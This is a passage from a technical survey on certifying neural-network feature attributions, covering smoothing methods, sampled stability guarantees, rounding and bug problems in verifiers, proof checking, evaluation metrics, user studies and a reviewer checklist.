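Anani and colleagues reached this limit at τ = 0.95, where the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method. Their standard settings were σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence and a radius of 0.10. With 100 copies at this confidence level, no pixel can be certified at τ = 0.95, because even if all the copies agree on a label, its true share could still be as low as 93.3% ($0.933^{100}$ is about 0.001).

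The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images and five networks, including ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. More noise raised the radius to 0.17 and 0.22, but most methods then certified fewer pixels. RISE certified the most pixels at the input layer, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards and divides it among each layer's neurons. The other gradient-based methods certified almost none there. Activation-based methods such as Grad-CAM, which build a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, did much better when applied at that layer.

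The share of certified pixels can be misleading because it also counts unimportant pixels. When $K$ is 5%, a method could certify up to 95% of the image without identifying a single important pixel. Plain gradients computed at the final layer of ResNet-18 certified nearly every pixel, but only because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. On grids of four images, they located the correct image no better than chance.

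Anani and colleagues therefore also measured localisation and the drop in the network's confidence after deleting the certified important pixels. RISE and LRP had the best balance across the three measures, though they did not run LRP on the transformer. RISE takes a lot of computation to certify. Each map used 6,000 masks, so 100 noisy copies of one image require 600,000 runs of the network.

When brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 lets 650 colour values change by one level each. This is more than ten times as many as Levine and colleagues' radius allows, but far less than the published attacks change.

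### Hiding features at random

Gaussian noise suits small changes in brightness. Xue and colleagues use multiplicative smoothing to certify that revealing more patches won't change a prediction. This method hides features at random instead of adding noise. Each feature keeps its value with probability λ and becomes zero otherwise, and the smoothed classifier averages the class probabilities over these random masks.

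Multiplying a hidden feature by zero removes it completely. Gaussian noise on the mask would not work here, because it would give the feature a small non-zero weight and some of its value would still reach the network.

The proof is short. Take two versions of the image, one with $r$ more features visible than the other. After random masking, they differ only if at least one of those $r$ features survives, which happens with probability at most $\lambda r$. Otherwise the network gets identical inputs. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so each average differs by at most $\lambda r$ between the two versions. If the top two classes have average probabilities $g_A$ and $g_B$ when only the explanation is visible, adding up to

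$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

features (rounded down) can't make another class overtake the first. A similar formula covers removing features from the full image.

Xue and colleagues use one shared random number to decide which features survive, since the argument doesn't require features to survive independently. Only 64 masks can then occur, so they run the network on all 64 and compute the average exactly. The resulting certificate is deterministic, but it still applies only to the smoothed classifier.

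The certified radii are small. Since $g_A - g_B$ can't exceed 1, the radius is at most 1 feature for λ = 1/2, 2 for λ = 1/4 and 4 for λ = 1/8. In the ImageNet experiments, each feature was one of 64 image patches. Attacks often failed to change the prediction even after adding up to half of the image, so the certificates are probably very conservative.

Smaller values of λ also hide more of the image and lower accuracy. ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy, while a vision transformer and RoBERTa, a language model, lost less. Xue and colleagues call the loss small, but in a 2025 follow-up, Xue and co-authors describe the same trade-off as severe.

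In the example network, with hidden features set to zero, $\{x_2\}$ is a stable explanation of (1, 1), because the network predicts class 1 with or without $x_1$. But it predicts class 2 whenever $x_2$ is hidden. If each mask counts as one vote, class 1 gets a share λ of the votes, so the classes tie at λ = 1/2 and class 2 wins below that. A certificate for even one added feature requires λ to be at most 1/2, so multiplicative smoothing can't certify this explanation, although running the original network twice proves that it is stable.

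Trying every combination may be better for larger inputs too. If the explanation contains 16 of 64 patches, there are only 1,176 ways to add one or two of the other 48. Running the original network on all of them would prove the claim for up to two patches, without smoothing or any loss of accuracy. For up to four patches, there are 213,052 combinations, so smoothing becomes more attractive.

Some models defend against attacks by voting over random subsets of the features. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) computes attributions for such models from the votes they have already produced, so the explanation needs little extra computation. The paper also proves robustness against attacks designed to preserve the explanation.

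### Estimating how often an explanation holds

The follow-up, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), drops the requirement that every addition be safe. It defines the stability rate as the share of all ways of adding up to $r$ features to the explanation that leave the prediction unchanged. Drawing additions at random and running the original network on each gives an estimate of this rate. This works with any model and any attribution method that selects a set of features.

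Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size. For an error of at most $t$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

An error of 0.1 with 90% confidence means $t = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so $N \ge \ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8$, or 150 samples. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so 150 samples are enough for 20 words or 50,000 pixels. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of samples to only 265, but reducing the error to 0.01 at 90% confidence increases it to almost 15,000.

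If every sampled addition preserves the prediction, a smaller sample is enough for a weaker conclusion. If more than 10% of additions changed the prediction, 22 random draws would all miss them less than 10% of the time ($0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$). Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard stability". The name is misleading because hard stability means no exceptions, and their theorem only shows that exceptions are probably rare.

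Each explanation tested consisted of the top quarter of the features, which for ImageNet images meant 49 of 196 patches. On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and random explanations had the lowest. The differences between methods were less clear on RoBERTa. The stability rate can also distinguish between similar explanations. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches, but SHAP's explanation was more stable when up to two patches were added.

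Jin and colleagues conclude that their method certifies more than multiplicative smoothing, whose guarantees stop at a radius of 1/(2λ). However, they plot different quantities on the same scale. For multiplicative smoothing, they plot the share of inputs with a proof that covers every addition, and for their own method, an estimate of the share of additions that are safe. That estimate can be close to 100% even if every explanation has an unsafe addition.

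Smoothing can still help. The network's output is a sum of contributions from groups of features, and each group contributes only when all its features are visible. Random masking preserves a group of $k$ features with probability $\lambda^k$, so it weakens large interactions the most. Jin and colleagues use this to show that if their theoretical lower bound on the stability rate is 80%, smoothing with λ = 1/2 raises the bound to 90%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rate itself rises, but the measured rates generally did. Smoothing with λ of at least 1/2 mostly preserved accuracy, especially for the transformers. The rate estimated after smoothing describes the smoothed model rather than the original network.

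### What the other 5% can contain

Suppose the stability rate is exactly 95% for additions of up to 10 of the remaining 147 patches. There are about 10<sup>15</sup> such additions, so about 50 trillion change the prediction. An attacker needs to find only one of these and doesn't have to search at random. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough for some high-stakes uses.

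The exception can also be very simple. Suppose adding one particular patch changes the prediction, as in Xue and colleagues' goldfish example. The stability rate for additions of at most one patch is still 99.3%, and 150 random draws would miss that patch 36% of the time. Testing each of the 147 patches once would certainly find it, with fewer runs of the network.

Even without an attacker, the rate depends on which perturbations are likely. Jin and colleagues give every addition the same probability, and there are far more large additions than small ones. At $r = 3$, about 98% of the additions contain exactly three patches, so the rate barely reflects what happens when a user reveals only one.

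Another kind of statistical guarantee covers future inputs. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) smooths the attribution map and applies conformal prediction, which uses past examples to set a limit that a new example should satisfy with a chosen probability. This doesn't require knowing the network's weights. But standard conformal guarantees hold only on average over inputs that resemble the past examples, and an attacker can choose an input that doesn't.

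### Choosing between proof and sampling

The methods differ in which model they describe as well as in how certain they are.

| | Verified bounds | Randomised smoothing | Multiplicative smoothing | Sampled stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model described | Original | Smoothed model or map | Smoothed model | Original |
| Covers | Every perturbation in the set | Every perturbation within an $\ell_2$ radius | Every addition of up to $r$ features | A share of the additions |
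| Confidence level | None needed | Yes | None needed with 64 fixed masks | Yes |
| Access needed | Weights and architecture | Outputs, or maps when certifying an attribution | Outputs, though fine-tuning helps | Outputs |
| Typical cost | One bound to hundreds of verifier calls | 100 to 8,192 noisy maps for an attribution | 64 runs | 150 runs |
| Models reached | Up to about 230,000 ReLUs for sufficient sets | ResNet-152, vision transformer | Vision transformer, RoBERTa | Vision transformer, RoBERTa |
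| What can still go wrong | Loose bounds, time limits, errors in the verifier | Unlucky sample, tiny radius, original model behaves differently | Lower accuracy, very small radius | Unlucky sample, rare exceptions that an attacker finds |

If an attacker may choose the input and the original network has to stay in use, only verified bounds or an exhaustive check of a small, finite set are sufficient. Smoothing is a reasonable alternative if the user can deploy the smoothed model and accept its lower accuracy. For routine checks on a large model with no attacker, the sampled stability rate is often more informative than either form of smoothing because it describes the model people use. It's also worth running an attack.

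## Checking the proof and judging whether the explanation helps

An attribution with a formal guarantee can still be wrong if the verifier has a bug, or if the deployed network computes slightly different numbers from those assumed in the proof. Researchers know how to address most of these problems, but few attribution tools use their methods. Even a correct attribution can fail to help the people who use it. Less is known about this, and almost all the evidence comes from attributions without proofs.

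### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat a network as if it computed with real numbers. But most networks use 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. The example network shows the effect at an unrealistically large input, (10,000,000, 1). Its scores should be 20,000,001 and 20,000,000.7, which gives the usual margin of 0.3. But 32-bit numbers of this size are 2 apart, so both scores round to 20,000,000 and the classes tie. CROWN would still report a margin of 0.3 because it cancels the two $2x_1$ terms first.

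Ordinary inputs and weights are much smaller, and rounding matters only when the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases. They took images that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had proved robust, and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the perturbed image with the smallest margin, and made random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until the network misclassified it. They ran the same networks with five standard implementations of convolution, on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample that the verifier had ruled out. The fast Winograd algorithm had the most, with counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases.

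Nobody would come across one of these images by chance, but the deletion algorithm tends to end up near one. It keeps freeing features until it can't free another without losing the proof, so its last successful proof often has very little margin left. In the four-pixel example, freeing the three weak pixels reduces the margin from 0.35 to 0.05. With hundreds of pixels, each with a small effect, the margin can be far smaller. Rounding is therefore a bigger worry for sufficient sets than for a typical robustness check.

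### Networks built to fool a verifier

Rounding errors can be a much bigger problem when someone who supplies the network exploits them deliberately. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that use these errors to make a complete verifier misjudge their robustness.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection against false proofs. CROWN proved 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so their first attack did not yield a false proof. They then designed a network to defeat CROWN. One neuron's input can reach zero within the perturbation set but never exceed it, so in exact arithmetic the neuron stays inactive. This neuron feeds one class's score, while the other class has a constant score of 0.0000001, so a tiny rounding error that switches the neuron on changes the prediction. The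 attack worked with all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by ten million makes them look normal.

An attacker can also exploit the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network instead of the verifier's. Suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. Adding them from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gives the correct total, 1. Adding the last two numbers first gives −100,000,000 after rounding, so the total is 0. A network can use this sum as a hidden switch that changes its predictions only on machines that add in the second order. A verifier that reasons perfectly about real numbers would miss the switch, because in real numbers the sum is always 1.

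The file that describes a network usually doesn't specify the order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, the standard exchange format, omits too much detail for anyone to verify an implementation from it. The few studies that do try to verify implementations work from a program, usually written in C, instead of an ONNX file.

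### Bugs in the verifiers

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but verification tools usually claim a proof without providing anything to check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, note that these tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable. Competitions have mostly caught false proofs by comparing the results of different tools, but this misses a false proof when no other tool can find a counterexample.

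In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) got round this by planting counterexamples. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept a point only if it survived both AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, and a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they measured, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

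Three well-known verifiers "proved" properties that these points violate. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on networks with tanh activations and on small vision transformers, for reasons nobody has established. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave 10 false proofs with their usual way of splitting, all on networks with average pooling. Both relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Two tools that agree may therefore share a mistake, so a reviewer who wants a second opinion should pick a verifier built on different code.

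The annual competition has adopted similar tests. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample, so a claimed proof almost certainly reveals a bug. This version is easier to game than the original, which mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't pass by never answering "proved". Another benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof.

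In the 2026 results, Ladner and colleagues list incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The counts range from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. Vibecheck, written with Claude Code, had none. The counts combine false proofs with badly reported counterexamples, so they overstate unsoundness.

The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample when numbers are inexact. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could correctly prove a property under the rules while another correctly refuted it. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses the required condition by less than 0.0001, the tool gets its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

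Verifier bugs that produce false proofs are awkward for attribution because they make the results look better. A false proof removes a feature that matters from the sufficient set, which makes the set smaller. With a verifier that always returned "proved", the method would produce an empty set for every image and rank first in any comparison based on size.

### Proofs that another program can check

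A verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf contains multipliers for its equations. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results must give a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the equations and limits at a leaf have no solution.

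For the example network, the proof that $\{x_2\}$ is sufficient at ε = 1.1 needs only two leaves. The input $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ ranges from −0.1 to 2.1. The first neuron is always active because its input is at least 0.8, but the second can be active or inactive. A counterexample would need $h_1 \le h_2 + 0.7$.

- If the second neuron is active, the equations are $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = 2x_1$. Multipliers of 1 and −1 give $h_1 - h_2 = x_2$, so a counterexample would need $x_2 \le 0.7$. But $x_2$ is 1.
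- If the second neuron is inactive, $h_2 = 0$ and a counterexample would need $h_1 \le 0.7$. But $h_1$ is at least 0.8.

The checker has to redo this addition and confirm that the two cases cover everything. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose the split or found the multipliers.

Isac and colleagues tested this on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where Marabou produced 113 proofs with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves and accepted every leaf in 97 of the proofs. They passed the rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds for each leaf and confirmed that Marabou's conclusions were right despite the faulty proofs. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than finding them.

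The low overhead figure is a little too favorable, because it was measured with some of Marabou's bound-tightening steps switched off, as those steps couldn't yet produce proofs. The proofs also didn't cover the preprocessing that Marabou does first. Memory is a more basic limit, since *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks the proofs by removing intermediate results that the final argument never uses.

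The proof checker also needs to be verified. Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so it could share the weaknesses it is supposed to catch. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues implemented the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which makes it possible to prove the checker itself correct.

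Sufficient sets suit this approach well. A deletion run may take many queries, but the last successful one proves that the final set is sufficient, so a user needs a certificate only for that query. Counterexamples show that the set is minimal, and anyone can check them by running them on the deployed network. A certificate for proved Shapley values, however, would have to cover every branch, because their intervals add up bounds from all of them.

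A checked certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but it still describes the network in ideal arithmetic. *Proof Minimization* acknowledges this and calls modelling a specific implementation an open challenge for the field.

### Rounding safely

Jia and Rinard warn that making ε slightly smaller than the value the verifier proved, or ignoring very small margins, does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a network can magnify them by any factor.

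Calculating the error works better. When a computer adds up $n$ products of weights and inputs, the total rounding error is at most about

$$n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

where $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers. For a neuron with 784 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 50, this is about 0.002. The limit holds whatever order the computer adds in, though not for Winograd, which computes different intermediate sums. A sound verifier can carry such limits through the layers, always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Some incomplete verifiers already do this. For a complete verifier, Jia and Rinard suggest a solver that rounds in the safe direction, and they consider this more practical than exact fractions. They also ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover, since a switch to Winograd or to 16-bit hardware can invalidate them.

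Another option is to remove the discrepancy from the network. Suppose all weights and neuron values are multiples of 1/16. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of 1/256. If the implementation's error stays below half of that, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer, and the deployed network agrees with the one the verifier analysed. The drawback is having to train the network in this form.

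### What deletion, insertion and fidelity measure

None of these checks shows whether an explanation picks out what matters. To test that, researchers usually change parts of the input in an order set by the attribution.

Deletion tracks the probability of the predicted class while replacing features with a baseline value, highest-scoring first, and a small area under the curve is better. Insertion restores features in the same order, and there a large area is better. μFidelity uses random groups of features $S$ instead of a ranking, and correlates each group's total score with the drop in output when the baseline replaces it:

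$$\text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to b})\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $x_{S \to b}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to the baseline $b$.

All three measures depend on the baseline. For example, the scores (0, 1) correctly give all the importance to $x_2$ for the margin of the example network at (1, 1). The possible groups are $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone, and both. With a baseline of 0, the margin drops by 0, 1 and 1, so μFidelity is a perfect 1. With a baseline of 2, which is just as far from the input, the margin drops by 0, −1 and −1, because raising $x_2$ helps the predicted class. μFidelity for the same scores is then −1, the worst possible value. With a baseline of 1, the input doesn't change and μFidelity is undefined.

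The deletion result also depends on which output is measured. With a baseline of 0, removing $x_2$ first scores better if the output is the margin or the class probability. If the output is the raw score of class 1, removing $x_1$ first scores better, because it lowers that score from 3 to 1, while removing $x_2$ lowers it only to 2.

Filling pixels with a constant also creates images unlike any the network saw in training, so the probability may drop because the image is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by removing the top-scoring pixels from the training images and retraining. Many popular methods then did no better than a random ranking. But retraining measures how much information the pixels carry for a new network, while a verified explanation is about the original network.

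### Randomising the network

An attribution that depends on the network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a lot. Those from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, barely changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training images, and checks whether the maps differ from those of the properly trained network.

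A valid proof doesn't guarantee that an explanation helps. If we swap the roles of the two inputs in the example network, so that only $x_1$ affects the margin, the deletion algorithm with a complete verifier changes its answer from $\{x_2\}$ to $\{x_1\}$ at ε = 0.5. With interval bounds on the separate scores, it returns $\{x_1, x_2\}$ for both networks. All of these sets are sufficient, but the interval-bound results reflect the verifier more than the networks.

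### Why papers report size

Deletion and insertion tests make little sense for a sufficient set, because its features aren't ranked and there is already a proof that they fix the prediction. Papers report the set's size instead, because the set of all features is always sufficient, and proving that a smaller set is sufficient is a stronger claim.

Explanation size is easy to misuse because it depends on ε, on the grouping of pixels, and on whether the average includes empty sets. It also ignores shape, so 100 scattered pixels count the same as 100 pixels along a pen stroke. For one digit on the MNIST network with 230,000 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues call the standard verified explanation "too large to be meaningful". In their alternative, the pixels with counterexamples cover only a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into another one. Only four more pixels become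 irrelevant, so the full explanation hardly shrinks and its size barely reflects the improvement they have in mind.

An explanation's size can be useful even if nobody reads the explanation. Wu, Li and colleagues, who introduced VeriX+, also used size as a warning sign for incorrect predictions and for images unlike the training data.

### Do attributions help people?

One test of understanding is whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output on new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with more than a thousand participants. People studied images and the network's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output for new images. The maps helped them understand a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background. For a classifier of leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart,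 only some methods helped. On ImageNet images chosen to show the network's failures, no method helped. A plausible reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the prediction, but for the ImageNet images people needed to know which features the network had detected in those parts.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, tested whether 320 lay users and 11 experts could tell when a classifier was right. Attribution maps were no more effective than showing similar training images. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic measures of map quality correlated poorly with how well people did, so a good deletion score is weak evidence that a map will help anyone.

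Attribution maps can also lead people to trust predictions they shouldn't. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to believe predictions, even incorrect ones, and didn't let them tell which were correct. A "formally verified" label could well make this worse, because people may take it to mean that the prediction is correct.

Nobody appears to have tested explanations from VeriX, FaVeX or FAME on users, or EVA's scores or the proved Shapley values. Bassan and Katz call their explanations "more useful to humans", but that was their own impression.

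The nearest substitute is evidence on Anchors, which also returns a set of features meant to fix the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who introduced Anchors, found that it let users predict a model's behaviour more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations like LIME's did. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a more tightly controlled test on text and tabular data and found no clear benefit from Anchors. LIME was the only existing method with a clear effect, raising users' accuracy in predicting the model on tabular data by about 11 percentage points. Users' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped them, which is a good reason to discount researchers' impressions of their own explanations.

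Feature sets that have been proved sufficient might do better than Anchors, since they are certain to be sufficient. But VeriX sets for small images contain 100 to 360 pixels, and a user can't easily use such a set to predict the network's output on a new image. Short sets of named features, like those for neural additive models, seem the best candidates for a first study.

### Soundness against usefulness

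The example network shows how narrow the useful range of ε can be. The minimum sufficient set is empty below ε = 0.3, $\{x_2\}$ from 0.3 up to 1.15, and the whole input from 1.15 on. The claim gets stronger as ε grows, but it distinguishes between the features only in the middle range.

The choice of verifier involves a similar trade-off. Exact verifiers give the smallest feature sets but work only on small networks. Bound propagation works on larger networks but keeps more features than necessary. Smoothing can handle models that no verifier can, but the resulting explanation is of the smoothed model, not the original. No current method gives a small feature set that holds over a large perturbation set for a large, unmodified network.

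Some people insist on proof because of how safety reviewers use explanations. A reviewer of the taxiway network may want to rule out that it reacts to something beside the painted lines. That is a claim about every image in some set, and one exception could put an aircraft off the taxiway. An unproved attribution looks the same whether or not an exception exists. Anchors' word sets looked almost perfectly reliable under sampling, but most weren't sufficient, and LIME and SHAP can give innocent explanations of discriminatory models. On this view, an unproved explanation can suggest what to test but shouldn't count as evidence in a safety case.

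One objection is that the proofs don't cover the changes users care about. A dermatologist, for example, wants to know whether the diagnosis would change if the patient had darker skin or the photograph had no ruler in it. A proof about independent brightness changes of 5% doesn't settle either question. Enlarging the perturbation ball until it contains those images also adds a vast number of images that no camera would take, and the sufficient set of pixels then tends to grow towards the whole picture. Separately, the user studies suggest that people often fail to benefit from attributions for reasons unrelated to sampling error.

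The second argument is harder to answer today, because soundness problems have known remedies, while there is no evidence yet that proved explanations help people. But it is an objection to the usual perturbation set, and a better set would address much of it. Some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe already use more meaningful sets. One places a generative model in front of the classifier and verifies over the generator's settings, so the perturbations are realistic shears of a digit. Another covers small movements of a camera in a room. A third converts paraphrases of a sentence to vectors and verifies the smallest box around them.

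All three are still limited. The camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. The sentence benchmark covers a network with 128 hidden neurons but not the language model that produces the vectors, so a new paraphrase may land outside the box. Users also have to trust that the generator produces the right variations. Even so, a proof that a diagnosis holds across realistic skin tones would help the dermatologist more than a much larger proof about noise.

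### A checklist for reviewers

1. Write the claim as one sentence beginning "for every input in this set". If that is impossible, find out the probability, the distribution and the confidence level.
2. Get the norm, the radius and its units. An ε of 0.1 means different things before and after the software rescales the pixels.
3. Generate ten inputs from the perturbation set and look at them. If none resembles a change that could happen in use, the proof may be correct and irrelevant.
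4. Identify the model that the proof describes. It may be a smoothed version, a copy with softplus in place of ReLU, or only the last few layers.
5. For scores, find out whether the guarantee covers the score or just the bounds behind it. A difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on the difference.
6. For a sufficient set, rerun the final query on a verifier with different underlying code, or ask for a certificate and an independent checker. One query is enough.
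7. Attack the free features on the deployed hardware, using the deployed number format. Also run a few thousand random inputs and check that every neuron stays within its claimed bounds, which is a cheap way to catch some verifier bugs.
8. Compare the smallest proved margin with a calculated limit on rounding error. If the network came from someone with a reason to cheat, ask for a proof that covers the actual implementation.
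9. Ask which features have counterexamples and which the verifier could not decide. Only the first group has evidence that it matters.
10. Repeat the explanation at a smaller and a larger radius, and once on a network with random weights. Be suspicious if the random network gets much the same answer.
11. Ask who has used this kind of explanation to do the task at hand, and whether they did better than people who saw only the prediction.
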